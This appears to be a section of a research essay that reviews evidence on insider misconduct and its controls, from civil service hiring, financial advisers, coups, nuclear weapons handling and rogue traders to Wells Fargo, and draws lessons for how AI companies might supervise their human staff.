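Dahlstrom, Lapuente and Teorell (2012), in *The Merit of Meritocratization*, asked 520 experts on 52 countries, mostly in Europe or the former Soviet Union, whether skills or political connections decided who got a public job. Countries that hired on skill had less corruption by the World Bank's measure, even after allowing for wealth, press freedom and political institutions. Lifelong careers, special employment laws, competitive salaries and formal entry examinations made no clear difference. The result for examinations casts some doubt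 on Rauch and Evans's merit index, half of which was based on them.

Both studies rely on opinions, and an expert who knows that a country has little corruption may assume that it hires fairly. Dahlstrom and colleagues therefore controlled for each country's corruption in 1996. Countries that scored one point higher on their seven-point merit scale still had about a fifth of a standard deviation less corruption in 2008. They also used each country's type of administration in the eighteenth century to predict how it recruits now, and again found a link between merit hiring and lower corruption. But a country that built an impartial bureaucracy in the 1700s may have acquired honest courts at the same time, and these could explain its lower corruption today.

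Researchers also disagree about why merit recruitment would help. *On mechanisms of meritocratic recruitment* notes that they have credited it with raising competence and improving cohesion, among other effects, but have not settled which effect produces the results. Dahlstrom and colleagues favour a different explanation, that merit recruitment separates the interests of officials and politicians. Officials who owe their jobs to their skills gain little by covering up for a politician, and the two groups can expose each other. In Marbella, in Spain, Mayor Jesús Gil replaced professional officials with his own appointees, and a corruption network developed that made some members hundreds of millions of euros. On the Swedish island of Gotland, the county governor let an important businessman build on a protected shore. A professional official on her staff exposed the decision, and the governor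 had to resign.

AI companies already hire engineers for their skills, so they have little more to gain from merit recruitment if it works by raising competence. If it works by separating interests, they could still gain a lot by making sure that the people who approve training runs do not depend for promotion on the researchers whose runs they refuse.

Job security may have shown no effect because it can both reduce and increase corruption. A secure official can refuse a corrupt order without losing her livelihood, but she can also take bribes with less fear of dismissal. Neither study could measure these effects separately, so a company shouldn't conclude that protecting staff from arbitrary dismissal is useless.

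Adopting a merit rule is also easier than following it. In *Outlawing the Spoils*, Schuster argues that researchers and aid agencies are wrong to treat a new civil service law as a sign that a government now hires on merit. Similarly, an AI company's published policy promising independent reviewers does not by itself show that its reviewers are independent.

### Indian officials who could not reach the top

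*The Glittering Prizes* (Bertrand, Burgess and colleagues, 2019) compared individuals within the Indian Administrative Service, rather than whole countries as Rauch and Evans had done. The service's few thousand officers run the main government departments. In 2015, 465,882 people took the entrance examination for 120 places. Officers seldom lose their jobs and get no performance pay, so promotion is one of the few rewards available.

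An officer must serve 30 years to qualify for the highest pay scale, which brings a raise of about 25% and a larger pension. Officers used to retire at 58, so anyone who joined at 28 or older had no realistic chance of reaching it. In 1998 the government raised the retirement age to 60, which opened the top scale to people who joined at 28 or 29, but not at 30 or later.

In 2012 and 2013, Bertrand and colleagues asked politicians, journalists, business leaders, campaigners and other officials to rate officers they knew of on a scale of 1 to 5. The questions covered effectiveness and probity, meaning how far the officer avoided using the job to make money. Among officers who joined before the reform, those who joined at an older age were rated slightly less effective. Someone who joined at 30 scored about a tenth of a standard deviation lower than someone who joined at 22. This gap disappeared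 among officers who joined after the reform.

If promotion prospects were responsible, the officers who joined at 28 or 29 should have improved most. The table shows how ratings changed between earlier and later recruits in the two older groups, relative to the change among people who joined at 27 or younger.

| Age on joining | Effect of the reform on access to the top scale | Change in effectiveness rating | Change in probity rating |
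|---|---|---|---|
| 28–29 | Opened it | +0.34 | +0.34 |
| 30 or older | None, still excluded | +0.24 (could be chance) | +0.60 |

The effectiveness ratings fit the theory only loosely, because the two changes are too close to tell apart statistically. The probity ratings don't fit it, because they improved most among people whom the reform still excluded from the top. So the study is better evidence that promotion prospects make officials work harder than that those prospects make officials more honest.

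Suspensions provide a second measure. About 1% of officers were under suspension in an average year between 1980 and 2012. The rate was about two-thirds of a percentage point higher for officers with no chance of reaching the top, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once Bertrand and colleagues allowed for a steady effect of age at joining. Older entrants' extra risk appears to have shrunk after 1998 even among officers who had joined before the reform, so a change in who applies can't be the whole explanation. Bertrand and colleagues also warn that politicians sometimes suspend officers for refusing to join in their corruption. Disciplinary records at an AI company could likewise be a misleading measure of misconduct if managers disciplined people for raising concerns.

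Promotion can also reward the wrong conduct. In *Traveling Agents*, Iyer and Mani describe how officers in the same service can advance through loyalty to particular politicians, which gives junior officers less reason to acquire skills. In *Organization of the State*, Xu, Bertrand and Burgess (2021) found that officers assigned to their home states by an allocation rule were seen as less effective and more likely to face suspension. *Social Proximity and Bureaucrat Performance*, a related paper by the same researchers, reports that these officers were also seen as more corrupt, yet were more likely to be promoted late in their careers. Incoming chief ministers favoured officers from their own home districts. If Ruth's promotion depends on one executive's favour, she has a reason to follow his instructions whether or not the company's rules authorise them.

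### Stealing less now to steal more later

An official may protect her job because of what she hopes to steal in it. Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2012), in *Corruption Dynamics*, studied this in India's rural employment scheme, which entitles every rural household to 100 days of paid work a year. If a villager worked ten days, an official could report twenty and keep the extra wages. Niehaus and Sukhtankar drew a sample of 1,938 households from the official records and compared those records with the work and pay the households reported. About three-quarters of the money had gone missing. This measure includes theft that no auditor had found, which complaint registers and suspensions miss.

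In May 2007 the state of Orissa raised the scheme's daily wage from 55 to 70 rupees, so officials could make more from each day of work they falsely reported. Some projects paid by output, at rates that did not change. Officials running these projects gained nothing immediately, but many had daily-wage projects coming up, so they had more to lose if they were caught.

Theft from the output-paid projects fell by about 78 rupees a day in each village council area, from an average of 102. Officials invented more work on the daily-wage projects where they had no more daily-wage projects ahead, and the increase was smaller where all the upcoming projects paid daily wages. Niehaus and Sukhtankar estimate that total theft rose 64% less than it would have if the wage rise had been temporary. They advise caution about the exact figure, and several of the estimates for output-paid projects were too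 imprecise to be conclusive.

Niehaus and Sukhtankar found no consistent effect of past gains, which should have restrained officials as much as expected gains if satiation, another possible explanation, were at work. They also did not find that senior officials had changed how often they visited.

The study supports the deterrence condition, in which people hold back to protect something they would lose on dismissal. It also shows that a wage premium may be too small to matter. Niehaus and Sukhtankar calculate that the officials' illegal income was at least 150 times their pay, so they were mostly protecting the opportunity to steal. A permanent crackdown would make each theft riskier, but it would also reduce what officials could expect to steal later. They would then have less reason to protect their jobs, which would partly offset the deterrent. A temporary crackdown only makes theft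 riskier, so its results can overstate what a permanent one would achieve. This is a reason to be careful with results from one-off audits such as the one Olken tested in Indonesia.

For most AI company staff, legitimate pay and equity are probably worth far more than anything they could steal gradually. The exception is someone who regularly sells small amounts of information. She has a reason to avoid reckless thefts while she expects payments from these sales to continue, but not if a buyer offers her so much for the model weights that she no longer needs the job.

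Detection by victims did little to stop corruption in Orissa. In *The Marginal Rate of Corruption in Public Programs*, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2013) report that workers received none of the wage rise, even though 72% of those questioned knew about it. Workers' potential earnings elsewhere seemed to limit the officials more than the threat of complaints did. A company whose misconduct has no obvious victim can expect even less help from complaints.

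### Financial advisers who lose their jobs and find new ones

American financial advisers have public disciplinary records that list their customer complaints, settlements, regulatory penalties and past employers. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used these records to follow all of the roughly 1.2 million advisers registered from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

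About 48% of advisers left their firm after misconduct, compared with 19% in an ordinary year. Of those who left after misconduct, 44% found another job in the industry within a year. So out of 100 offenders, about 73 were still advising customers a year later, 52 at the same firm and 21 at another, and 27 were out of the industry.

Rehiring reduced the penalty for misconduct but did not remove it. The firms that hired offenders tended to pay less and already employed more people with misconduct records. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in customers who are unlikely to check an adviser's record, while others profit from a clean reputation.

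Among advisers who left a firm without misconduct, 52% found another job in the industry within a year, only eight percentage points more than among offenders. This comparison probably understates the stigma, because people who leave voluntarily may be retiring or changing careers, while many offenders presumably want to stay and can't. The records also don't reliably distinguish dismissals from resignations. Some firms settle weak complaints because a settlement costs less than a dispute, and a new employer might reasonably ignore such complaints. But the high rate of repeat misconduct suggests that many of the records were a real warning.

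These advisers found new jobs even though anyone could look up their history, and AI engineers have no comparable public register. But an AI company has good reason to reject someone who sold a rival's weights, because she might sell its weights too. A financial firm, by contrast, can profit from an adviser who cheats customers, at least until they complain. The adviser figures are therefore most relevant to misconduct that a new employer would tolerate or even like, such as launching products without waiting for approval.

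### Misconduct among new colleagues

When several people on a team break rules, they may be influencing each other, dishonest people may have chosen the same employer, or one bad manager may be pressing everybody. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) separates these explanations by studying mergers between financial advisory firms. When two firms with many branches merge, advisers in one branch may gain a colleague with a record of misconduct while those in another branch of the same firm do not. Few advisers would have chosen their branch with the merger in mind, and all the branches come under the same new management.

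An adviser who gained a colleague with a misconduct record became about 37% more likely to commit misconduct. Dimmock and colleagues calculate that each case leads to an average of 0.59 more cases through its effect on other advisers. The influence was stronger between people of the same ethnic background, who may have talked to each other more. This supports the idea that advisers learn misconduct from each other, because weaker supervision at a branch should affect everyone there about equally.

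A 37% increase is small in absolute terms when misconduct is rare. If one adviser in 200 would otherwise offend in a given year, the increase raises that to about one in 146. Part of the increase might come from better detection, since a complaint against one adviser could prompt customers or compliance staff to examine the others at the same branch.

Quispe-Torreblanca and Stewart (2019), in *Causal peer effects in police misconduct*, studied about 35,000 officers and staff of London's Metropolitan Police between 2011 and 2014. To estimate peer effects, they used the changes in each person's colleagues when officers moved between groups. A 10% increase in colleagues' past misconduct raised a person's own later misconduct by about 8%. A risk of 5% a year, for example, would rise to 5.4%.

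An officer who joins a new group may also get a new supervisor, a new district and different members of the public, any of which can affect their misconduct record. If the new supervisor reports more of what they see, for example, misconduct can appear to have spread when only the reporting has changed. Quispe-Torreblanca and Stewart designed their analysis to reduce such problems. But Simpson and Kirk (2023), in *Is Police Misconduct Contagious?*, looked for a similar effect in another force, among Dallas officers who worked together, and found no clear evidence of one. Contagion is therefore better established for financial advisers than for police.

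None of these studies varied both colleagues and formal rules, so none directly shows which has more influence. The effects are roughly similar in size. The certainty of an audit cut missing spending in Olken's Indonesian villages by a little under a third, while having a colleague with a record of misconduct raised financial advisers' own misconduct by a little over a third. But stealing road money and cheating customers are different acts, and an audit is only one kind of formal control.

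The effects of colleagues and formal rules also depend on each other. Suppose a new engineer on Ruth's team mentions that he has skipped written approval for months. Ruth might conclude that good engineers don't bother with it, which weakens a professional norm. Or she might conclude that nobody checks, which lowers her estimate of the chance of being caught. In the second case, he would influence her less if she heard that the company was checking. Whenever the company found one person skipping approvals, it could examine the whole team's edits, then tell the team what it found and what happened to the person responsible.

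## Cases from armed forces and nuclear weapons

An army can overthrow the government that employs it, and political scientists have long argued about why most armies don't. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington gave much of the credit to professionalism. He argued that if politicians leave purely military questions to officers and keep politics out of promotions, officers come to regard obeying the civil authorities as part of their job. He called this arrangement objective control.

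Peter Feaver, in *Armed Servants*, treats soldiers much as Becker and Stigler treated policemen. Civilian leaders can't watch everything their soldiers do, and soldiers obey if they expect to be caught and punished for disobeying. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, Feaver's idea of disobedience includes stalling and leaking to the press to undermine a policy. Feaver argues that American officers and civilians disagreed widely during the Cold War, but that officers mostly complied because monitoring was easy and punishment seemed likely.

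The two accounts are hard to test against each other, because an officer who would never disobey and an officer who expects to be caught behave the same way. Both may also be partly right. *Principled Agents* (2017) adds the culture of each armed service to Feaver's framework, much as Akerlof and Kranton added identity to the economics of pay. An AI company following Huntington would give its engineers more autonomy and expect professional conduct in return, while one following Feaver would spend money on logs and enforce its rules.

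### Coups and rank

Coups are the extreme case of soldiers acting without authority. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, counted 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 229 succeeded. Officers who already belonged to the political elite, such as army chiefs and defence ministers, succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, compared with 29% for other officers. In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh sorted plotters by military rank and also found that coups led by more senior officers succeeded more often.

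Singh argues that officers try to join the winning side. Many of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They did not want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause, so they tried to guess what everyone else would do. A general can use his connections and control of information to make a coup look as if it has already succeeded, which is much harder for a captain. Feaver's calculation still applies, but an officer in the middle of a coup can't tell which side will have the power to punish him.

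Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana and that his data start only in 1950. Orbach studied a coup attempt in Tokyo in February 1936, in which junior officers occupied part of the city and some senior generals were inclined to support them. It collapsed after the emperor, whom the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to put it down. Beliefs about who had the right to command therefore mattered, not only guesses about who would win. A review in The Strategy Bridge, *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, makes a similar point about Ghana in 1967, where loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters.

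The success rates also omit plots that officers abandoned because nobody would join them. Generals may attempt a coup only when they are fairly sure of winning, in which case the gap between 76% and 29% overstates the advantage of rank. Rank very likely still gives some advantage, which limits how well a chain of command can check senior staff. If the head of research at Ruth's company falsely told her staff that the board had approved sending a model's weights to a partner, they might well comply, as the nurses in Hofling's experiment did.

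Some rulers protect themselves by setting up presidential guards or militarised police outside the army's command. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) found that these rival forces make coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because they give some soldiers a reason to resist. But they don't reliably prevent attempts. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), which summarises De Bruin's later book, reports that they can anger the army enough to provoke new attempts, and that a failed coup is then more likely to become a civil war. A reviewer for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) was "unimpressed" with how well they prevent coups. Similarly, an independent safety team in a company can stop an executive only if its members gain something by resisting her, or at least don't lose their jobs for it.

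Other rulers promote officers for loyalty. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, argues that rulers who fear a coup also hold back officers who have proved competent, because an officer who can win battles could also organise a coup. Such rulers also restrict training, make tactical decisions at headquarters and discourage officers from talking to each other. Officers then stop reporting bad news. Earlier scholars had thought that rulers who feared coups would encourage military expertise, since expert officers would understand how risky a coup is.

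The best evidence in Talmadge's *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (2013) that promotion, training and command practices affect how well an army fights comes from one army at different times. Iraqi forces fought better late in the war with Iran, after Saddam Hussein changed all three, and became ineffective again after the war. Other things changed in those years too, so the comparison isn't conclusive. A chief executive who promoted only people who never argued with her would probably face fewer leaks and refusals, but she would also hear less about dangerous test results.

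### Always and never

In an abstract reproduced in Contemporary Thinkers' *Samuel Huntington*, Feaver describes the central problem of civilian control as how to have a military that can do anything civilians ask but does only what they authorise. The problem is most acute with nuclear weapons. A government wants a weapon that always works when the proper authority orders its use and never works otherwise. Most measures that prevent unauthorised use make authorised use a little harder. For example, a lock that opens only with a code stops a thief from using the weapon, but it also stops a loyal crew if the code doesn't arrive.

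American nuclear forces combine several controls because each has a different weakness. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each of the two must know enough about the work to notice if the other does something wrong. At air bases, one person checks everyone who enters a "no-lone zone", where this rule applies, briefs them on safety and keeps count of who is inside.

The armed forces also continually check whether people are fit for nuclear duties. Under the Personnel Reliability Program, a commander certifies each person after a review of their records. Supervisors, medical staff, colleagues and the person themselves must then report anything that might affect the person's judgement, such as heavy drinking or a family crisis, and the commander can remove them from nuclear duties until the problem is resolved. This can catch problems that arise years after hiring.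 But someone who expects treatment for depression to damage her career has a reason to avoid the doctor, and if she does, her commander will know less about her condition than he would without the programme.

Coded locks on nuclear weapons don't depend on the character of the people nearby, but somebody still has to manage the codes. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the US Air Force for years set one unlocking code to eight zeros because it feared that a real code would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the people responsible for making sure missiles would launch when ordered had disabled a control meant to prevent unauthorized launches. AI companies face a milder version of the same conflict whenever they let an on-call engineer bypass an approval to repair a system at night.

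### The flight from Minot

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot air base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana carrying six nuclear warheads that nobody on board knew about. The crew were supposed to be moving twelve cruise missiles without warheads, six under each wing. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) and Major General Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* for the Air Force explain how this happened.

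Planners at Minot had decided to send a different six missiles from those first scheduled. Staff were ignoring the squadron's signed weekly schedule and working from informal slides prepared by a very junior airman. Some of the slides did not show the change, and a week later the original six, still carrying their warheads, were back on the official schedule. Staff at Minot then had four chances to notice the mistake.

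| Who should have checked the missiles | What happened |
|---|---|
| Crew opening the storage building | Did not properly check, and missed the warheads |
| Crew towing the missiles | Did not check, and began connecting the trailer while the first crew was still at work |
| Crew chief at the aircraft | Did not check |
| Flight crew | Checked one missile, on the side that had no warheads |
| Towing crew at Barksdale | Followed the procedure and found the warheads |

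This is a clear case of the failure described in the models of shared approval, where each reviewer relies on the others. Raaberg found that staff trusted each other but never verified what they heard. They had also been taking shortcuts for a long time. Crews habitually started the next job before finishing the first check, which should take about 45 minutes. They had once used placards and orange cones to mark missiles without warheads, but by 2007 they used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had stopped requiring a signature and a check of serial numbers each time bomber weapons changed hands. Inspectors noticed none of this, and some inspections involved preparing only one aircraft.

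Raaberg reported that the crew could not have armed or launched the missiles, although they could have dropped them in an emergency. The technical locks therefore still guarded against arming or launch by a crew who didn't know what they were carrying, even though the controls that relied on people had failed one after another.

The Defense Science Board blamed the low status of nuclear work as well as sloppiness. In 1990, a general on the Air Force's headquarters staff worked on nuclear weapons every day, but by 2007 the most senior person who did so was a colonel. B-52 and weapons crews estimated that they spent 5% to 20% of their time on the nuclear mission. One experienced aircraft commander told the board, "The nuclear mission is all about procedures; the conventional mission is about operational results." An ambitious officer could easily conclude that conventional work would do more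 for her career. An AI company could create the same problem by giving its release checks to junior staff and its senior posts to people who launch products.

That diagnosis also suited people who wanted more money for nuclear forces. The *Phase I Report* of a separate Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management found that focus, expertise and discipline had eroded. But Kristensen objects in *The Minot Investigations* that the task force's second report went beyond fixing problems to promoting new nuclear weapons. The evidence that crews skipped checks is much stronger than the evidence that low status made them do it.

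### Cheating at Malmstrom

The Defense Science Board contrasted Minot's bomber crews with land-based missile crews, who worked only on nuclear weapons and remained "tightly focused" on them. Six years later, the Air Force discovered that many of these missile officers were cheating on their tests.

Launch officers at Malmstrom air base in Montana took a monthly test with a pass mark of 90%, according to Raatz (2014), *Air Force Global Strike Command taking aggressive action to address crew force*. Stars and Stripes' *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns* reports that investigators looking into drug use found test material on officers' phones, and that the inquiry implicated about half of the base's roughly 200 launch officers. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* lists what 79 of them had done: four had sent answers, 28 had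 both sent and received them, 39 had received material (nine after asking for it), three had asked for it without success, and five had known and said nothing.

Few of the Air Force missile officers who cheated on their tests seem to have needed the answers to pass. Deborah Lee James, the secretary of the Air Force, concluded that officers had cheated to get perfect scores because commanders used the scores to decide whom to promote. When she ordered a retest of the whole missile force, 97 of the first 100 people passed, which Air Force Global Strike Command said was the usual rate. The retest is weak evidence about those who cheated, since the Air Force had by then taken the 34 officers it suspected off missile duty, but it suggests that most missile officers did not find the test difficult to pass.

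The monthly test had become a promotion tournament of the kind Lazear and Rosen describe. Only a score of 100% was safe, and an honest 95% looked like a weakness. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model explains why officers cheated, because the test rewarded recall at the expense of honesty, which nobody measured. The Air Force later made the tests pass/fail. An AI company that ranked its teams by their scores on a safety checklist would give them a similar reason to share the answers.

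Malmstrom also shows how a professional norm can work against an employer. These officers had passed reliability checks and worked in pairs, so each had a colleague whose job included noticing misconduct. Many of them instead helped each other cheat, which came to light only because of the drug inquiry. The Air Force punished supervisors as well as cheats. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Malmstrom Cheating Investigation Wraps Up* reports penalties for the junior officers ranging from letters of counselling to courts-martial, and the resignation of the base's missile commander. Nine other leaders lost their posts, although Jacobson (2014), in *ICBM Force Leaders Removed from Command in Cheating Scandal*, quotes a general saying that none had been directly involved. Holding supervisors responsible gives them a reason to look for cheating but also to hide any they find.

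The Air Force tried to learn from people it had not accused. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015), a review team visited all three missile bases, interviewed 835 airmen and surveyed another 1,800. This was a better way to learn about everyday rule-breaking than waiting to discover more of it by accident.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory in Maryland since 1980. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

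Investigators traced the spores to a flask Ivins controlled and found that he had spent unusually long hours alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the letters went out. A National Academy of Sciences committee reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, and some of his colleagues never believed he was guilty.

If he was, almost every control on people had failed. He had a security clearance and more than 20 years of service. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later concluded that his history of mental illness should have disqualified him. It also found that the Army could have learned of this history by looking more closely at the medical records he had agreed to let officials see. The laboratory had no two-person rule, so he could work alone with anthrax. Electronic records showed when he came and went, but not what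 he did there.

The chance of detection was also much lower than the national attention to the crime might suggest. The FBI first spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government later paid him about $5.8 million to settle his lawsuit. Prosecutors suggested that Ivins acted partly to revive his troubled vaccine programme. If they were right, his attachment to his career gave him a motive instead of deterring him.

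### Two men who may have prevented a war

In September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches.

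Much of the story rests on Petrov's own account, and his influence on events is uncertain. He could not launch anything himself. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no Soviet leader would have ordered a nuclear strike based on a single warning system. Russian officials had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because other people would still have had to decide whether to strike. Petrov also may not have disobeyed anyone, since his job included assessing alarms, although a more timid officer might have reported this one as genuine.

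In October 1962, American ships near Cuba dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, the exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who held the same rank as the captain, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced.

Orlov told this story decades later. Commanders of other submarines on the mission have doubted that the captain gave such an order, and the evidence does not firmly support popular versions in which three officers had to agree before firing. Even in Orlov's account, Arkhipov argued with the captain face to face rather than mutinying or acting in secret, and his rank made him hard to ignore.

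Neither Petrov's case nor Arkhipov's is a good argument for employees acting alone. They are better evidence for giving the people who first see warning signs the expertise to doubt them and the standing to say so. Even this evidence is weak, because an officer who wrongly dismissed a real warning might leave no survivors to report it. Still, if Petrov or Arkhipov had thought only about obeying, the alarm might have been passed on as real or the order carried out. An AI company that replaced people in similar roles with software would lose the chance that one of them might object.

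### Law, careers and clearances

AI companies can't easily copy everything that supports these controls. Under military law, soldiers can go to prison for disobeying a lawful order or leaving their post. An engineer who refuses to run a job usually faces dismissal at worst, and she can resign at any time. This makes her harder to command, but it also makes it easier for her to refuse a dangerous instruction.

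Officers also tend to spend their whole careers in one service. A captain who leaves the US Air Force can't move to a rival American air force at the same rank, and for decades officers who left before completing 20 years lost their entire pension. Few AI company employees have so much to lose. Military careers also give supervisors many years to observe someone, although that isn't always enough, since the Army had more than 20 years to observe Ivins.

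A security clearance gives the employer information that a private company can't get itself. Government investigators can check criminal and intelligence records, interview former neighbours and require the employee to report foreign contacts. Some AI company staff hold clearances for government work, but their employers can't demand one for every engineer with access to model weights. American law also limits what companies can ask about an employee's health. A company may therefore learn that a foreign service has approached an engineer only if the engineer or a colleague mentions it. Most of the employees in MITRE's experiment did not report such a message.

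## Cases from banks

Banks resemble AI companies more closely than armies do. Bank staff can resign whenever they like, many earn large bonuses, and a single trader can commit billions. Three of the best-documented failures involve traders who took huge positions without authority: Nick Leeson at the British merchant bank Barings, Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale and Kweku Adoboli at UBS.

The main accounts are the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarises the official British inquiry; Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), written by the bank's own inspectors; and the *Final Notice* (2012) in which Britain's Financial Services Authority explained why it was fining UBS £29.7 million.

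| | Barings | Société Générale | UBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | £827 million, or £927 million with the cost of closing the positions | €4.9 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Duration | About two and a half years, to February 1995 | 2005 to January 2008 | Concealment from December 2008, large losses from June to September 2011 |
| Supervision | Several lines of management, none of which took responsibility | No direct manager for two and a half months, then an inexperienced one | A new supervisor in another country |
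| Warning that managers missed | Huge profits from supposedly low-risk trades | Questions from a futures exchange | Four breaches of risk limits in a month |

### Supervisors who did not supervise

Leeson ran Barings' Singapore office and was its head trader. He also controlled the back office, which processes and settles trades, so he was in effect checking his own work. The Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament that nobody at Barings had accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities for the whole of 1994 (Hansard, 1995).

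Kerviel's manager resigned in January 2007, and Société Générale did not replace him until April. In the meantime, the desk's most senior trader signed off most of its results without properly checking them, and in March Kerviel signed off the results of his own main account. By the end of that month he had built up a hidden position of €5.5 billion. The new manager had never run a trading desk. He checked that the desk stayed within its overall risk limit but did not review the records of individual trades, which the inspectors believe would have exposed the fraud. His superior knew he was inexperienced but gave him little help.

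At UBS, Adoboli's desk moved to a new division in April 2011. Its old supervisor had sat near the traders in London, but the new one worked in the United States. Some of the computer reports meant to reveal suspicious trades kept going to the old supervisor, who was no longer responsible for the desk.

### Profits that nobody wanted to question

Managers at all three banks saw profits that should have puzzled them. Barings thought Leeson's trades were almost riskless, yet at one point they brought in more than 60% of its worldwide revenue from derivatives. Kerviel declared €25 million from trading on the bank's own account in 2007, but his authorised strategy could explain only about €3 million. Adoboli's desk made $9 million in all of 2010 and $52 million in the second quarter of 2011. UBS expected some increase because it had raised the desk's risk limits, but revenue grew several times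 faster than the limits.

Bank bonuses gave managers little reason to investigate. At Barings, a manager who looked too closely at Leeson's profits risked losing most of his own bonus. The bank's draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit of £102 million after it had put the same amount into its bonus pool, but they left out £185 million of losses that Leeson had made that year. With those losses included, Barings would have had about £19 million to divide between staff and shareholders, not £204 million.

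The traders' motives are less clear. Société Générale's inspectors found no sign that Kerviel had stolen money, but his hidden trades increased his official results and so the bonus he could hope for. International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth* reports that he got €60,000 for 2006, asked for €600,000 for 2007 and received half of that. Such a bonus encourages the same reckless gambles as a promotion contest, because the trader shares in the gains while the bank bears nearly all the losses. The British inquiry could not establish Leeson's motives, partly because Singaporean law kept documents from it. The Herald reported that the Governor of the Bank of England saw no evidence that Leeson had benefited personally.

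The FSA gives no figure for Adoboli's bonus, but it reports that his desk exceeded its risk limits four times between 23 June and 15 July 2011 and that UBS disciplined nobody for it. On one of these occasions, the supervisor congratulated the desk on the day's profit and reminded it to ask permission next time. At his trial for fraud, which ended in a seven-year prison sentence, Adoboli claimed that his actions resulted from the bank's culture, according to HuffPost UK's *UBS Fined £29.7m Over Rogue Trader Kweku Adoboli* (2012). He had an obvious motive to blame the bank, but the supervisor's congratulations lend his claim some support.

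### Control staff who followed the procedure

Société Générale and UBS, unlike Barings, had separate departments to check their traders. Société Générale's inspectors found that control staff rarely broke the bank's procedures, but did no more than ask the required questions and accept Kerviel's answers. When they found very large anomalies, they didn't tell their superiors unless a procedure required it. When the futures exchange Eurex wrote to the bank in November 2007 about Kerviel's trading, including purchases worth nearly €1.2 billion in two hours, the bank passed on his explanation.

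UBS's operations staff saw their job as helping traders clear up discrepancies rather than challenging the traders. Junior staff had come to expect a lot of discrepancies from Adoboli's desk, so further ones didn't alarm them. The FSA also notes that some support staff hoped to become traders, which may have made them side with the people they were checking. An AI company would have the same problem if its safety reviewers hoped to join the research teams whose training runs they reviewed.

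In July 2008, prompted by the Kerviel case, UBS reviewed its defences against rogue trading and found nothing that a rogue trader could systematically exploit for long. The review identified a weak "culture of challenge", however, and suggested a closer look at the part of the business where Adoboli worked. He began concealing trades five months later. In December 2010 a follow-up review concluded that communication and training had solved the cultural problem, and that the closer look was unnecessary because auditors had recently covered the desk. The FSA had also been satisfied with UBS's plans.

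### Wells Fargo

Between January 2011 and March 2016, the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales misconduct, including opening accounts that customers had not asked for. In the bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), the independent members of its board blamed the sales targets and the way managers enforced them.

Leaders of the retail bank set targets that they expected only half of its regions to meet. They passed these down to regional managers, who passed them on to the branches. At each level the bank ranked people against one another and based their bonuses and promotion prospects on the results. In the worst areas, senior bankers rang their subordinates several times a day to ask about sales. The targets were properly authorised and the chain of command transmitted them as intended, but they made misconduct more likely, including the opening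 of fake accounts, which the bank had not sanctioned.

Employees who cheated mentioned pressure more often than bonuses, and many feared dismissal if they missed their targets. In those circumstances, the threat of losing a job can encourage cheating. Suppose a banker would lose $40,000 if she were dismissed, and the chance of dismissal is 20% if she misses her target but 5% if she opens fake accounts to meet it. Her expected loss is then $8,000 if she stays honest and $2,000 if she cheats. If the bank doubled what she stood to lose, the advantage of cheating would double from $6,000 to $12,000. Better detection or lower targets would reduce the incentive to cheat, but higher pay would not.

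The bank's own data fit this account. The share of new accounts into which customers deposited more than a token sum fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, as the targets became harder to reach. It began to recover in 2013, when the bank slowed the growth of its targets, and passed 95% by 2016. But the bank also started to watch sales practices more closely in 2013, so the recovery could be due to easier targets, closer scrutiny or both.

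Managers passed pressure down the hierarchy much more easily than staff passed bad news up. Some regional leaders told their superiors that the targets were unrealistic, but the superiors blamed individual wrongdoers rather than the targets. Risk managers answered mainly to the heads of the businesses they were meant to monitor. In May 2015 the board's risk committee asked how many people the retail bank had dismissed for sales misconduct, and was told 230. The true total was far higher, with 1,327 dismissals in 2014 alone.

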